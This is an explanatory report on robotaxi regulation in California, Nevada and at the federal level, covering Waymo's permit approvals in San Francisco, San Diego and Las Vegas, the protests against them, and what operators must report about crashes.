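In a second round of comments, San Francisco calculated from federal data that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of injury crashes than the average human driver. It counted at least four injury crashes with the driving system on. The CPUC checked the reports and found that a safety driver was aboard in all four. In three, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, once while the safety driver was driving manually. Waymo said its car had not touched anything in the fourth.

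The CPUC also objected to the city's arithmetic. The city had taken about 1.9 million miles of driving over six months, scaled the result up to 100 million miles and compared it with a national average that mixed motorways with city streets. The criticism was fair, because with so few crashes, one more or one fewer would have changed the rate greatly. But it also applies to the CPUC's own finding that Waymo had "a good safety record", which rested on the absence of injury crashes among the cars with nobody at the wheel. Those cars had presumably covered even fewer miles.

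Commissioner John Reynolds said in a CPUC (2023) press release that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers. He added that he believed the technology could make roads safer.

The CPUC approved Waymo's application on 10 August 2023, along with a similar one from Cruise. Waymo could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night, with no limit on the size of its fleet. The CPUC expected the company "to be thoughtful in how it chooses to operate", which is not an enforceable condition. The agency reserved the power to change, suspend or revoke the permit, and promised to work on better data. New reporting requirements followed in November 2024.

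San Francisco challenged the decision, but the permit remained in effect. In one filing, SFMTA complained that the CPUC had evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars had interfered with the city's streets, but had not investigated them or limited the service. The figure covers driverless cars in general, so it doesn't show how many involved Waymo.

### Rulemaking 25-08-013

In 2023, the CPUC repeatedly told its critics to take their complaints to a *rulemaking*, the kind of proceeding in which it writes or changes its own rules. The current one is Rulemaking 25-08-013, which replaced a proceeding from 2012. A draft of the opening order, the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle*, gives the rulemaking a broad scope. The CPUC opened it on 28 August 2025 and held a first conference with the parties on 9 January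 2026 (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026).

The CPUC also asked the parties about robotaxis that had stopped during a power cut in December 2025, a question taken up in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The first draft ruling, which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September, left that subject alone. It dealt mainly with administration:

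- **New areas.** A company that expands would not have to repeat the 30 days of driving before it carries passengers. Los Angeles had wanted a repeat for major changes, such as the first use of freeways. Waymo argued that a company already carrying passengers had the necessary experience.
- **New vehicles.** A company in the paid driverless programme would need a Tier 2 letter and an updated passenger safety plan before it used a new model. The Ioniq 5 would then need approval from both agencies.
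- **Airports.** Companies in the unpaid driverless pilot could serve airports for the first time. All driverless services would have to address airport risks in their safety plans and get written approval from CPUC staff as well as the airport.
- **Suspended permits.** Once the DMV had restored a company's permit, CPUC staff could usually restore theirs without a vote. San Francisco wanted to confine this power to pilots with a safety driver.
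- **Maps.** Companies in two more programmes would have to publish their operating areas and conditions. Tesla objected that these could be trade secrets, although the DMV already publishes much the same information for driverless cars.

The CPUC could not vote on the draft before 8 October. On 8 December, Hale (2026) reported in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* that the CPUC had voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports. The approved text was very probably a revised version of Baker's ruling. According to Hale, the CPUC had dropped its own approval step, so a company with the right permit now needs only the airport's consent. If this was the revised ruling, it is less restrictive for companies than the September draft. The CPUC may have changed other parts too, so it is safest to treat the new vehicle requirement as unconfirmed.

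The rulemaking was due to stay open after that vote. The next ruling should decide whether robotaxis may carry unaccompanied children, and on what terms.

KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that ride-hailing drivers and local officials called on the CPUC to put local leaders in charge of driverless cars. The CPUC refused a similar request from Los Angeles in 2023, saying it would not delegate its authority over passenger carriers. The legislature has been a little more receptive. Starting in 2028, a new law will allow local penalties when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

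## San Diego, November 2025 to September 2026: the approvals in order

Waymo needed approval from both the California DMV and the CPUC before it could charge for driverless rides in San Diego. The DMV gave its approval in November 2025, but the CPUC did not give its own until August 2026. Public rides began on 1 September, 284 days after the DMV's decision.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
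| DMV approval to Waymo's filing with the CPUC | 21 November 2025 to 28 January 2026 | 68 |
| Protest period | 28 January to 17 February | 20 |
| End of protest period to CPUC staff's request for more information | 17 February to 1 May | 73 |
| Waymo's answer | 1 May to 15 May | 14 |
| Waymo's answer to CPUC approval | 15 May to 14 August | 91 |
| CPUC approval to first public riders | 14 August to 1 September | 18 |

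The CPUC's part took 198 days, and the 68 days before it were Waymo's own.

### A larger area and a new vehicle

SanDiegoVille (2025) reported that Waymo announced its plans for San Diego in November 2025 with the support of Mayor Todd Gloria. On 21 November the DMV amended Waymo's deployment permit, which dates from September 2021. The amendment added San Diego, Sacramento and much of the land around Waymo's existing service areas, and allowed Waymo to use the Ojai. The permit now extends across 18 counties, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026).

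The permitted conditions, set out in Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), did not change. The cars may use every type of road at any speed limit, day and night, in rain and fog. They may not drive without a human when snow or ice widely covers the road, a restriction that has little effect in San Diego.

Waymo then had to send the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan. It had done this within eight days of the DMV's approval in 2024 and within nine days in 2025, going by the dates in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). This time it took almost ten weeks. Waymo doesn't appear to have explained why, but the new plan had to cover a new vehicle as well as a new area.

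The plan, filed with Advice Letter 0004, also described new features. Riders could change their pickup point in real time, sound the horn to find the car, and use a prompt on the car's screen to show that they urgently needed help. If a trip broke down, Waymo's support staff could send another car.

### The protests from San Diego

Both protests came from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), the public agency that runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, and from its Taxicab Advisory Committee. OB Rag's *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (2025) reported that the committee had voted in November 2025 to recommend formal protests to both state agencies, a ban on driverless cars at San Diego's airport, and a request that the state restore local control. The committee's chair, city councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, was mainly worried about people who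 support their families by driving.

The MTS board voted almost unanimously in January to protest and to back the airport ban, according to State of This City's *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026). By then the DMV had approved the city, so only the CPUC still had to decide.

MTS made three arguments to the CPUC:

- Waymo's cars could stall and block streets or trolley tracks, disrupting buses, trolleys and transport for disabled passengers. It pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.
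- Waymo would harm the taxi trade.
- Cities and counties had no authority over where driverless cars operated, and they should have a say.

The committee focused on taxi drivers and small businesses. It argued that taxis already faced stricter local rules than Uber and Lyft, and that a driverless service without local regulation would widen the gap. It asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request.

The CPUC also received 29 letters of support, which represented 111 organisations by Waymo's (2026) count. These organisations included the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups for blind people. No other local agency in the new territory, which included Oakland, Sacramento and Long Beach, protested.

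### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. At about 5 pm these requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

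These details come from answers that Waymo (2026) gave to questions from a CPUC judge on 30 January, two days after it filed Advice Letter 0004. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 63.

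Waymo pointed out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It knew of only two cars that first responders had to move by hand. The judge had also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo didn't say. The length matters for MTS because a trolley can't get around a stopped car, as a bus sometimes can.

Waymo said it had since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It could also mark an area as blacked out, so its cars would need less help there. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo had claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential, and it released those for this event voluntarily.

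### Waymo's reply

Waymo answered the protests on 24 February. Its main argument was that they were not valid protests under General Order 96-B, the CPUC's rules for advice letters. The rules allow a protest only on the grounds that:

- the company did not give proper notice
- the request would break the law or a CPUC order, or lacks authorisation
- the analysis or data contain material errors or omissions
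- the same request is before the CPUC in a formal proceeding
- the request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for an advice letter
- the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, as long as deciding this would not reopen an earlier order

Objections to policy do not count, as San Francisco learned in 2023. Waymo noted that neither MTS nor the committee had disputed that its application was complete or its safety plan adequate. San Francisco had sought local control in an earlier proceeding, proposing that companies start with limited trials run jointly with local authorities. The CPUC rejected this in 2020 because it would create a "patchwork of local regulations" and give cities a veto.

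Waymo was right about the rules. MTS might have done better to challenge the safety plan, for example by arguing that it omitted important information on how Waymo would protect riders in a citywide power cut. CPUC staff later asked Waymo for more information on that subject. But this argument would have done little to protect the trolleys, because the plan is about the people inside the car.

### What CPUC staff asked in May

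On 1 May staff asked Waymo for more information on two subjects, unaccompanied minors and the safety of riders during major disruptions.

The CPUC's 2020 decision prohibits anyone under 18 from riding alone in a robotaxi. In March 2026 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed a complaint alleging that Waymo was carrying unaccompanied minors, according to the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Setting Prehearing Conference* (2026). The union wanted the CPUC to fine Waymo and suspend its permit until it complied. It also argued that weak enforcement gave Waymo an unfair advantage over other ride-hailing companies. Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* attributed the complaint to the California Gig Workers Union, which represents Uber and Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo.

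Staff did not mention the complaint when they approved Waymo's request, but it probably prompted the question. In its January answers to the judge, Waymo had asked the CPUC to lift the ban because the company considered the risks similar to those on public transport or in an Uber.

Waymo replied on 15 May with a supplement, Advice Letter 0004-A. On minors, it described its age requirement for opening an account, how it detects minors in the car and intervenes, and how it enforces its terms of service. On disruptions, it described its incident response teams, the changes it can make to operations, and how it keeps riders informed.

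Staff found the supplement "responsive to its request for additional information", meaning only that Waymo had answered the questions. The approval letter contains no figures on how many minors ride alone or how often Waymo catches them.

Staff also opened a second, shorter protest period, which ended on 28 May. Eight supporters wrote in. Nobody protested, including MTS, although the supplement dealt with the kind of disruption MTS had warned about.

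### What the July announcement rested on

When Waymo announced on 8 July that it would soon go driverless in San Diego, its request had been with the CPUC for 161 days, and staff had suspended it until 25 September for further review. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026) explains that suspensions are common, that the end date is a maximum, and that the company keeps its existing permissions in the meantime.

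The DMV's November approval was a sufficient basis for the announcement. According to KTVU's *Waymo in Wine Country?*, the DMV's list of approved areas applied to both driverless testing and deployment. Waymo could therefore legally run empty cars in San Diego whatever the CPUC decided.

Waymo very probably didn't need CPUC approval to put its own employees in those cars either. The CPUC licenses companies that carry passengers for compensation, and an employee testing the service doesn't pay a fare. In a 2022 press release, the CPUC described the DMV's permit as the prerequisite for all testing and its own as "an additional requirement for carriers". Neither agency appears to have published a ruling specifically on employee rides. If the CPUC did regard them as passenger service, Waymo also had a CPUC permit for free driverless rides, though it is unclear whether that permit extended to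 San Diego.

Waymo also said in the announcement that it expected to welcome the public "soon". It had good reason to be confident, since staff had approved both of its earlier expansion requests, but it could not charge the San Diego public for driverless rides until staff approved this one.

### The approval of 14 August

CPUC staff approved the request on 14 August, with immediate effect. They dismissed the protests for much the same reasons Waymo had given. Their job was to check whether the updated plan met the requirements of the 2020 decision, and the protesters were trying to reopen that decision.

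Staff said competition with taxis and local control were matters for Rulemaking 25-08-013, and the safety of the cars on public roads was a matter for the DMV. They also corrected the committee for calling Waymo's service a kind of transportation network company, since California, unlike Florida, puts robotaxis in a separate category.

This answer was legally sound but not much use to MTS, because the DMV had made its decision almost nine months earlier. In the rulemaking, Waymo had argued that the power cut raised no safety issues that the CPUC needed to address there, and the CPUC's September draft left it out. Before the service opened, no agency appears to have publicly answered MTS's practical question about cars stopping on trolley tracks.

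### How much delay the review caused

The San Diego request took three to five times as long as Waymo's 2024 and 2025 expansion requests. The 2024 request drew more protests, so protests alone can't explain the difference.

The extra questions cannot account for how long the approval took either. Only 27 days passed between staff's request on 1 May and the end of the second protest period. The longest waits were the 66 days between Waymo's reply to the protests and staff's questions, and the 78 days between the end of the second protest period and the approval. Staff did not explain either wait in the approval letter.

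The wait probably did not delay Waymo much in San Diego itself. At the earlier pace, approval would have come in March. But Waymo had only begun testing there with specialists aboard in January, according to *Waymo speeds across America* (Muller, 2026), and in July it was still preparing to remove them from the cars. Tampa, where Waymo needed no state approval, opened to the public on the same day as San Diego. Waymo had planned to open San Diego in mid-2026, so the review delayed it by a couple of months at most, and perhaps not at all.

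The wait for approval may have held Waymo back more elsewhere in California. Until 14 August Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in Oakland or Sacramento, or use the Ojai for such rides anywhere in the state. Electrek reported that almost 1,000 new Ojais were sitting in Arizona. How many Waymo would have sent to California is unknown, and the company said it would expand only gradually after the approval.

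### The launch and its aftermath

On the day of the approval, Waymo said its immediate focus was San Diego (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Six days later, a reporter for the Times of San Diego (2026) took a driverless ride from Balboa Park, so at least some of the cars were running without specialists by 20 August. The ride was uneventful apart from a quick stop when a man stepped into a crosswalk.

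Waymo carried its first public riders on Tuesday, 1 September, according to ABC 10News' *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). The service area was about 40 square miles, from Pacific Beach and Point Loma on the coast through Mission Valley and downtown to Barrio Logan. Waymo kept its cars off the freeways at first, although its permit allowed freeway driving. In late October Waymo extended the service north to La Jolla. The extension should not have needed a new application, because both agencies had already approved the whole city.

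Opponents can ask the five commissioners to review a decision by their staff. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024) records that four of the bodies that had protested against the 2024 expansion asked for a review after staff approved it. The commissioners upheld the approval in June 2024. There is no sign that MTS or its committee has asked for a review since August 2026, or that any San Diego agency has taken formal action against the service.

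The airport ban is the only item on the MTS board's list that local officials could still put in place. Waymo did not serve San Diego International Airport when it launched, and it told the CPUC in January that airports typically control access through their own permits. But MTS doesn't run the airport, so its board can only try to persuade those who do.

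## Las Vegas, June to September 2026: the permit to charge fares

Nevada's DMV lets a company run empty cars on the company's own certificate, but the company needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority to charge for rides. The Authority published notice of Waymo's application on 16 June 2026 and approved it on 20 August. Waymo carried its first public riders on 14 September, 90 days after the notice. In San Diego, the CPUC's review alone took 198 days.

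Most of the permit's terms concern fares, records and the treatment of passengers. The Authority also attached a condition about where and how the cars may drive, although state law largely bars it from regulating that.

### Did the employee rides need a permit?

Chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which Assembly Bill 69 created in 2017, bars an autonomous vehicle network company from doing business without a permit. NRS 706B.030 defines such a company as an entity that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles "for compensation". Waymo's employees were riding in driverless cars in July, before the company had its permit. If nobody paid, those rides would seem to fall outside the definition.

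Two other sections make this less certain. NRS 706B.160 sets out what a company must do "if a fare is charged", and NRS 706B.200 requires a receipt that itemises "the fare, if any". Legislators evidently expected permit holders to provide some free rides, but that doesn't mean free rides require a permit. A company that normally charges might give new customers a free trip, or a casino might pay for its guests' rides, which would be compensation without a fare. The chapter doesn't define compensation, so its wording alone can't settle the question.

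Zoox's 2025 permit is harder to explain because it covered only free rides. If free rides needed no permit, it gave Zoox no new permission. Zoox may have wanted a permit in place so that it could add fares later, or the Authority may interpret compensation more broadly when a company carries the public. The Authority doesn't ignore free transport, as the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) for August lists two operators of free customer shuttles seeking a formal exemption from the ordinary carrier rules.

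Waymo probably didn't need the permit in July to carry its own employees, because letting them test the company's product without one is much easier to justify than carrying the public. Electrek wrote that the July service was open to "employees and invited guests", while Waymo's own post mentioned only employees. If outside guests did ride in Las Vegas, even for free, the Zoox permit suggests the Authority might have wanted Waymo to get its permit first. Under the Authority's rules, companies can ask for an advisory opinion on such questions, but there doesn't appear to be a published one on employee rides.

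### The application and the fee

The Authority's detailed rules, in *Chapter 706B* of the Nevada Administrative Code, have been in force since August 2018. An applicant must describe its service, its fares, its technology and the experience of the people who will run the operation, and provide an insurance policy with the required $1.5 million of cover. The rules don't specifically require crash records or test results, though the Authority can request whatever it needs for "a full understanding of the application".

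If something is missing, the Authority has 10 business days to tell the company, which then has 15 working days to fix it. The Authority also publishes a notice in a local newspaper, at the applicant's expense, with a deadline for protests. It may hold a hearing but doesn't have to.

The fee depends on how many cars the company wants to use in its first 12 months. It starts at $6,000 for up to 100 cars and rises to $420,000 for up to 7,000, or $60 a car at the top of each band. The fee for any larger fleet is $500,000. The permit states the limit the fee covers, so the fee scale in effect lets the company choose its own cap.

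The limit counts vehicles "cumulatively", so a car that replaces a wrecked one apparently counts as an additional vehicle. The fee scale covers only the first year, and it is unclear what limit, if any, applies after that.

NRS 706B.130 requires the Authority to issue the permit within 30 days once it has a complete application and decides that the company qualifies. The statute sets no deadline for that decision. It also doesn't require the Authority to consider whether Las Vegas needs more cars for hire, an omission that became the taxi companies' main complaint.

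Permit holders pay an annual charge based on their Nevada revenue. It ranges from $1,000 for a company earning up to $250,000 to $800,000 for one earning more than $16 million. A fleet of 1,000 cars would pass $16 million a year if each car took in about $44 a day, so a company running every car allowed by a 1,000-car permit would almost certainly pay the maximum. The Authority may use the money only to cover the cost of regulating these companies.

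### From the permit to the first ride

A company must inspect each car before using it for passengers, and at least once a year afterwards. The inspection must ensure that the car works properly and safely under chapter 482A, the DMV's part of the law, and any federal rules that apply. The company then sends the Authority an affidavit that the car meets these requirements, and the Authority may issue a decal for the windscreen.

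This is also self-certification, but for each car rather than each model. An Authority inspector may stop a robotaxi that is logged on to the service and check its decal and markings, which include lettering at least two inches high. But the rules forbid the inspector from using this check to determine whether the car complies with chapter 482A, so a Waymo with a faulty sensor would pass if its decal and markings were in order.

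The rules on fares are stricter:

- **Rates.** The company must file its base rate with the Authority before using it, and publish its rates and the way it calculates fares on its website or in its app.
- **Estimates.** It must offer each passenger an estimate before the passenger gets in.
- **Payment.** It may accept only electronic payment, and must send a receipt afterwards.
- **Emergencies.** During a declared emergency it may not charge more than the base rate already on file.

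A company may not charge more or less than the rates in its application. Read strictly, this rule would prohibit the higher prices that ride-hailing companies charge at busy times. But the statute refers to a "method" for calculating fares, so a company could probably vary its fares with demand if it filed the formula in advance.

The company also may not take a longer route than necessary, which the statute defines as any route other than the cheapest for the passenger. The statute makes an exception for a car acting within its operational design domain or technological capabilities. For example, a robotaxi that isn't designed for freeways may take a slower, more expensive route through the city.

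A permit holder must have a policy against discrimination and may not charge extra because of a passenger's disability. It must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible car and, if it can't send one, direct them to another provider that can, "if available". Neither this rule nor Florida's rideshare law requires a company to have any accessible cars, but Nevada does require the referral.

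### Waymo's case, docket 26-06007

Waymo asked to use up to 1,000 cars in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026). It wanted the Authority to keep some of its application confidential, and the Authority made a redacted copy available at its Las Vegas office.

Two similar applications, from Tesla and Aviari Services, went to the commissioners at the same meeting. The Nevada Transportation Authority had published Tesla's notice on 5 June. The August agenda lists Aviari as a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber. Dnistran reported in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* that Aviari plans to use cars from Zoox and from Motional, a Hyundai subsidiary. The fees in the table are calculated from the published scale.

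| Applicant | Docket | Cars in the first 12 months | Application fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Robotaxi | 26-05015 | Up to 5,000 | $300,000 |
| Waymo | 26-06007 | Up to 1,000 | $60,000 |
| Aviari Services (Uber) | 26-07015 | Up to 1,000 | $60,000 |

The commissioners approved all three unanimously on 20 August. The numbers are upper limits, and the companies may fall well short of them. Eric Early, chief engineer of Tesla's Cybercab, told the meeting that the company didn't expect to have 5,000 cars in service within a year. Tesla's representatives said they would be "extremely happy" with 2,500.

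The Nevada Transportation Authority said staff would issue each permit only after verifying that the company had met the conditions in its order, so Dnistran was slightly early in writing that the companies had received their permits. Before carrying anyone, the companies had to provide inspection documents, proof of insurance and their rates. They also had to provide information about their customer apps so that the Authority could check features such as receipts and accessibility.

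It is unclear when the 30-day limit for issuing the permit began. If the vote on 20 August was the decision that Waymo qualified, the Authority had to issue the permit by 19 September, even if staff hadn't finished checking. If the decision was complete only once staff had verified everything, the 30 days began later. Waymo opened on 14 September, before either deadline, so the difference didn't affect it.

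A company also loses its permit if it doesn't start service within 120 days of receiving it, unless the Authority allows more time. Waymo had until at least 18 December and started in less than a month.

### Who decides where the cars may drive

The orders of 20 August require a company to get the Authority's approval before it changes its operational design domain, its *geofence* (the mapped boundary that the cars may not leave) or its operating parameters. Waymo would need approval, for example, to extend its service to another part of the county or to drive in weather that its approved domain excludes. California's DMV imposes a similar requirement, but Nevada's DMV has no power to impose one.

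The Authority's power to do this is doubtful. Under NRS 706B.080, its regulations may not "conflict with or regulate any matter described in chapter 482A". Chapter 482A defines the term "operational design domain", so on a plain reading the Authority is regulating a matter that the legislature reserved for the DMV.

The first of two reasonable replies is that NRS 706B.080 restricts regulations, meaning general rules, while this condition is part of an order about one company's permit. The distinction is weak, because it would let the Authority impose on every applicant, one at a time, a condition it couldn't put in a rule.

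The better argument for regulating a geofence is that it also marks out a service area, which transport regulators ordinarily deal with. Several limousine applications on the August agenda, for example, covered only trips that start or end in Clark County. This is a good argument for controlling the boundary of a taxi service, but a less convincing one for rules on weather or speed, which have more to do with how the car drives.

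The Authority had gone further with Tesla in July, allowing the company an interim fleet of 10 cars. *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026) reported that this permit limited the cars to 45 mph and an approved corridor along the Strip, and required "appropriate human supervision". If that meant a person in the car, it would contradict chapter 482A, but the phrase might also cover someone watching remotely.

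No company appears to have challenged any of these conditions publicly. Waymo had little reason to, since it had received everything it asked for and a lawsuit would have delayed its launch. A challenge is more likely if the Authority refuses an expansion. Until then, Nevada's taxi regulator, rather than its vehicle regulator, has some control over where robotaxis operate.

### The taxi companies' objections

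Seven Las Vegas taxi companies and the firm that manages them filed a protest against Aviari's application on 13 August, the deadline. They run more than 1,000 of the roughly 3,530 taxis the state allows in Clark County. Much of the protest, which is in the papers for the August meeting, also applied to Waymo.

The taxi companies' main argument was economic. Nevada has limited the number of taxis for decades because too many could destabilize the trade and congest the streets. It also fixes taxi fares. The three robotaxi applications together sought up to 7,000 cars, almost twice the number of taxis, with fares set by the companies that run them. The taxi companies argued that driverless cars would take passengers from taxis, so the same limits should apply to both. They warned that approval could eliminate thousands of jobs.

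The protesters also questioned whether robotaxis were ready for Las Vegas. They cited Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, and the Waymo cars that needed towing after getting stuck in crowds and traffic in San Francisco over the 4 July weekend. They also cited NHTSA's demand for information from robotaxi companies about interference with emergency crews. Large events and sudden road closures are routine in Las Vegas, so these were sensible questions about Waymo. They were less useful against Aviari, because the protesters didn't know whose cars it would use.

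That was partly because they hadn't seen the application. They had made a public records request for it but hadn't received even a redacted copy by the time they filed. They asked the Authority to release it, hold a hearing and delay its decision. The companies could perhaps have read a redacted version at the Authority's office, since the rules require the notice of each application to say where the public can read it.

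Before the commissioners met, the Authority's presiding officer rejected the protest and a request to join the case as a party. The order described the arguments as "substantively identical" to ones already rejected. The earlier ruling probably came from Tesla's or Waymo's case, since theirs were the other two pending applications.

The taxi companies' economic argument had a legal weakness. It relied on a policy in chapter 706, the state's general law on motor carriers, that discourages harmful competition. But NRS 706B.110 forbids the Authority from applying chapter 706 to a robotaxi company that operates within chapter 706B. The legislature decided in 2017 not to limit the number of robotaxis, and the Authority had no clear power to reverse that decision.

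The complaint about unequal treatment is still fair. At the same August meeting, a limousine company that wanted no more than four vehicles had to apply for a certificate of "public convenience and necessity", which robotaxi companies don't need. A separate Taxicab Authority regulates taxis in Clark County, so the agency that approved the robotaxis didn't have to manage their effect on the local taxi trade.

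Clark County had a different grievance. A county spokesperson told Gioino that the county doesn't authorise robotaxis but is "directly impacted" by them, and gave the fire department, business licensing and the airport as examples.

When the state announced the approvals, Kristopher Sanchez, director of the department that includes the Authority, supported its commitment to "evaluate the existing regulatory framework" and adjust it when appropriate. He gave no timetable. The Authority can amend its own rules on matters such as fees and accessibility, but the legislature would probably have to act to limit fleet size or create any general power to judge how the cars drive.

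### The September opening

Waymo was promoting the service before it had permission to charge for it. On 13 August, a week before the vote, Waymo (2026) announced a partnership with the Las Vegas Raiders football team and its home, Allegiant Stadium, where riders would have a dedicated pick-up and drop-off area. Under the Authority's kerb rules, a robotaxi on call may not wait in a passenger loading zone, or within 50 feet of a taxi stand, unless it is serving a particular rider. The dedicated area should make these rules easier to follow.

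Waymo opened the service to the public on Monday, 14 September, as Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. It initially covered the area around the Strip. According to Herger, the service ran north along the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east.

Waymo very probably charged fares from the first day, although the launch reports don't confirm this. Herger counted Las Vegas as the 16th American metropolitan area where Waymo ran a "commercial" driverless service, and Waymo had just obtained approval to run one there. If Waymo did charge from the first day, Authority staff must have finished their checks and issued the permit between 20 August and 14 September. The Authority doesn't appear to have announced the date.

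On 6 October Waymo said that a new silver version of the Ojai, with a revised interior, would start carrying riders in Las Vegas within weeks. Each of these cars needs its own inspection and affidavit before it can carry passengers, and each counts towards the 1,000-car limit. Waymo opened with a few dozen cars, so the limit is unlikely to constrain it soon. As of early December, neither Waymo nor the Authority appears to have announced a change to the approved driving area.

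## What companies must report once the cars are running

Waymo must report certain crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, wherever it operates in the United States. California also requires reports to both of its robotaxi agencies. Nevada requires two crash summaries and an annual business report, all confidential, in addition to the federal reports. Colorado and Florida appear to require nothing beyond the crash laws that apply to any other car.

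### The federal minimum

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. No later amendment appears to have replaced it as of early December 2026. The order applies to named manufacturers and operators, which can face civil penalties if they fail to report.

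The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash counts even if the robotaxi touches nothing, for example if someone alleges that its sharp braking made two other cars collide. The deadline for reporting a crash depends on its outcome.

| Result of the crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | Five calendar days after the company learns of the crash |
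| None of these, but more than $1,000 of expected property damage | The 15th of the following month |
| None of these and $1,000 of damage or less, if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object | The 15th of the following month |

The first row covers everyone in the crash, so an airbag going off in the other car is enough to require a report. But if another driver scrapes a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, Waymo doesn't have to report it.

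The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. It must update a five-day report if it later learns something important, but it doesn't have to search for new information.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 request to keep collecting the reports for three more years, explains that the agency relaxed the deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. NHTSA expects the lighter rules to cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

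Four extra days probably make little difference in most cases. The argument is weaker where it relies on companies to report bad news voluntarily. In 2024 NHTSA reached a settlement with Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

### What the 30 seconds mean

The order covers a crash if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The Colorado Sun wrongly described this window as a reporting deadline in August 2026, when it wrote that NHTSA requires operators "to report crashes within 30 seconds".

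Without this rule, a company might not have to report a crash under the order if the system had switched off, or a human had taken over, a moment before the impact. Two minor crashes in Denver illustrate the rule. In January 2026 a Waymo was driving itself through a construction zone when its test driver took over and hit a parked pickup truck at about 6 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13816* (2026) and the Colorado Sun. In June another Waymo was pulling towards the kerb on Columbine Street when it switched to manual mode and touched an SUV at 3 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15666* (2026).

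Both reports list the driving system as "Verified Not Engaged". Waymo presumably had to file them anyway because the system had been driving seconds earlier.

### What NHTSA publishes

NHTSA posts the reports online as a spreadsheet and adds to it every month. Anyone can look up the company, the vehicle model, the city, the type of road, the worst injury and a short account of the crash. The agency gives the month but not the day, and it withholds the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number.

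A company may ask NHTSA to keep three further items confidential: the version of its driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. Whether the car was within its domain matters to a state that approves those domains, as California does. In *Rise of the machines*, a study of these records, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly every narrative, and some companies had blacked out the whole text.

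The larger gap is that companies don't have to disclose how many cars they run or how far they drive, according to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. By August the data included more than 3,000 reports, about two-thirds of them linked to Waymo. That could mean that Waymo's cars crash often or that Waymo has by far the most cars on the road, and readers can't tell which from the reports alone.

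The order also covers only crashes. The Waymo cars that stalled during San Francisco's power cut would appear in the crash data only if one of them led to a collision. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents as possible defects.

### Nevada: two summaries, then silence

Nevada's DMV requires a crash report within 10 business days, but only from companies that are testing and only for crashes that cause an injury or more than $750 of estimated damage. The company submits the police report or, if the police didn't write one, the state's ordinary crash form. The DMV treats these documents as the company's confidential property and releases them only with the company's consent or under a court order.

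A company carrying paying passengers reports to the Nevada Transportation Authority instead. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, the chapter on robotaxi permits, requires two summaries. One covers the first six months of operation and is due within seven months of the permit. The other covers the first 12 months and is due within 13. Each must give:

- the number of crashes in Nevada while the cars were providing rides
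- the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injury or death
- the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for property damage

Waymo very probably received its permit between 20 August and 14 September 2026, so its first crash summary is due between 20 March and 14 April 2027, and its second between 20 September and 14 October 2027. The statute requires no crash summaries after that, regardless of fleet size.

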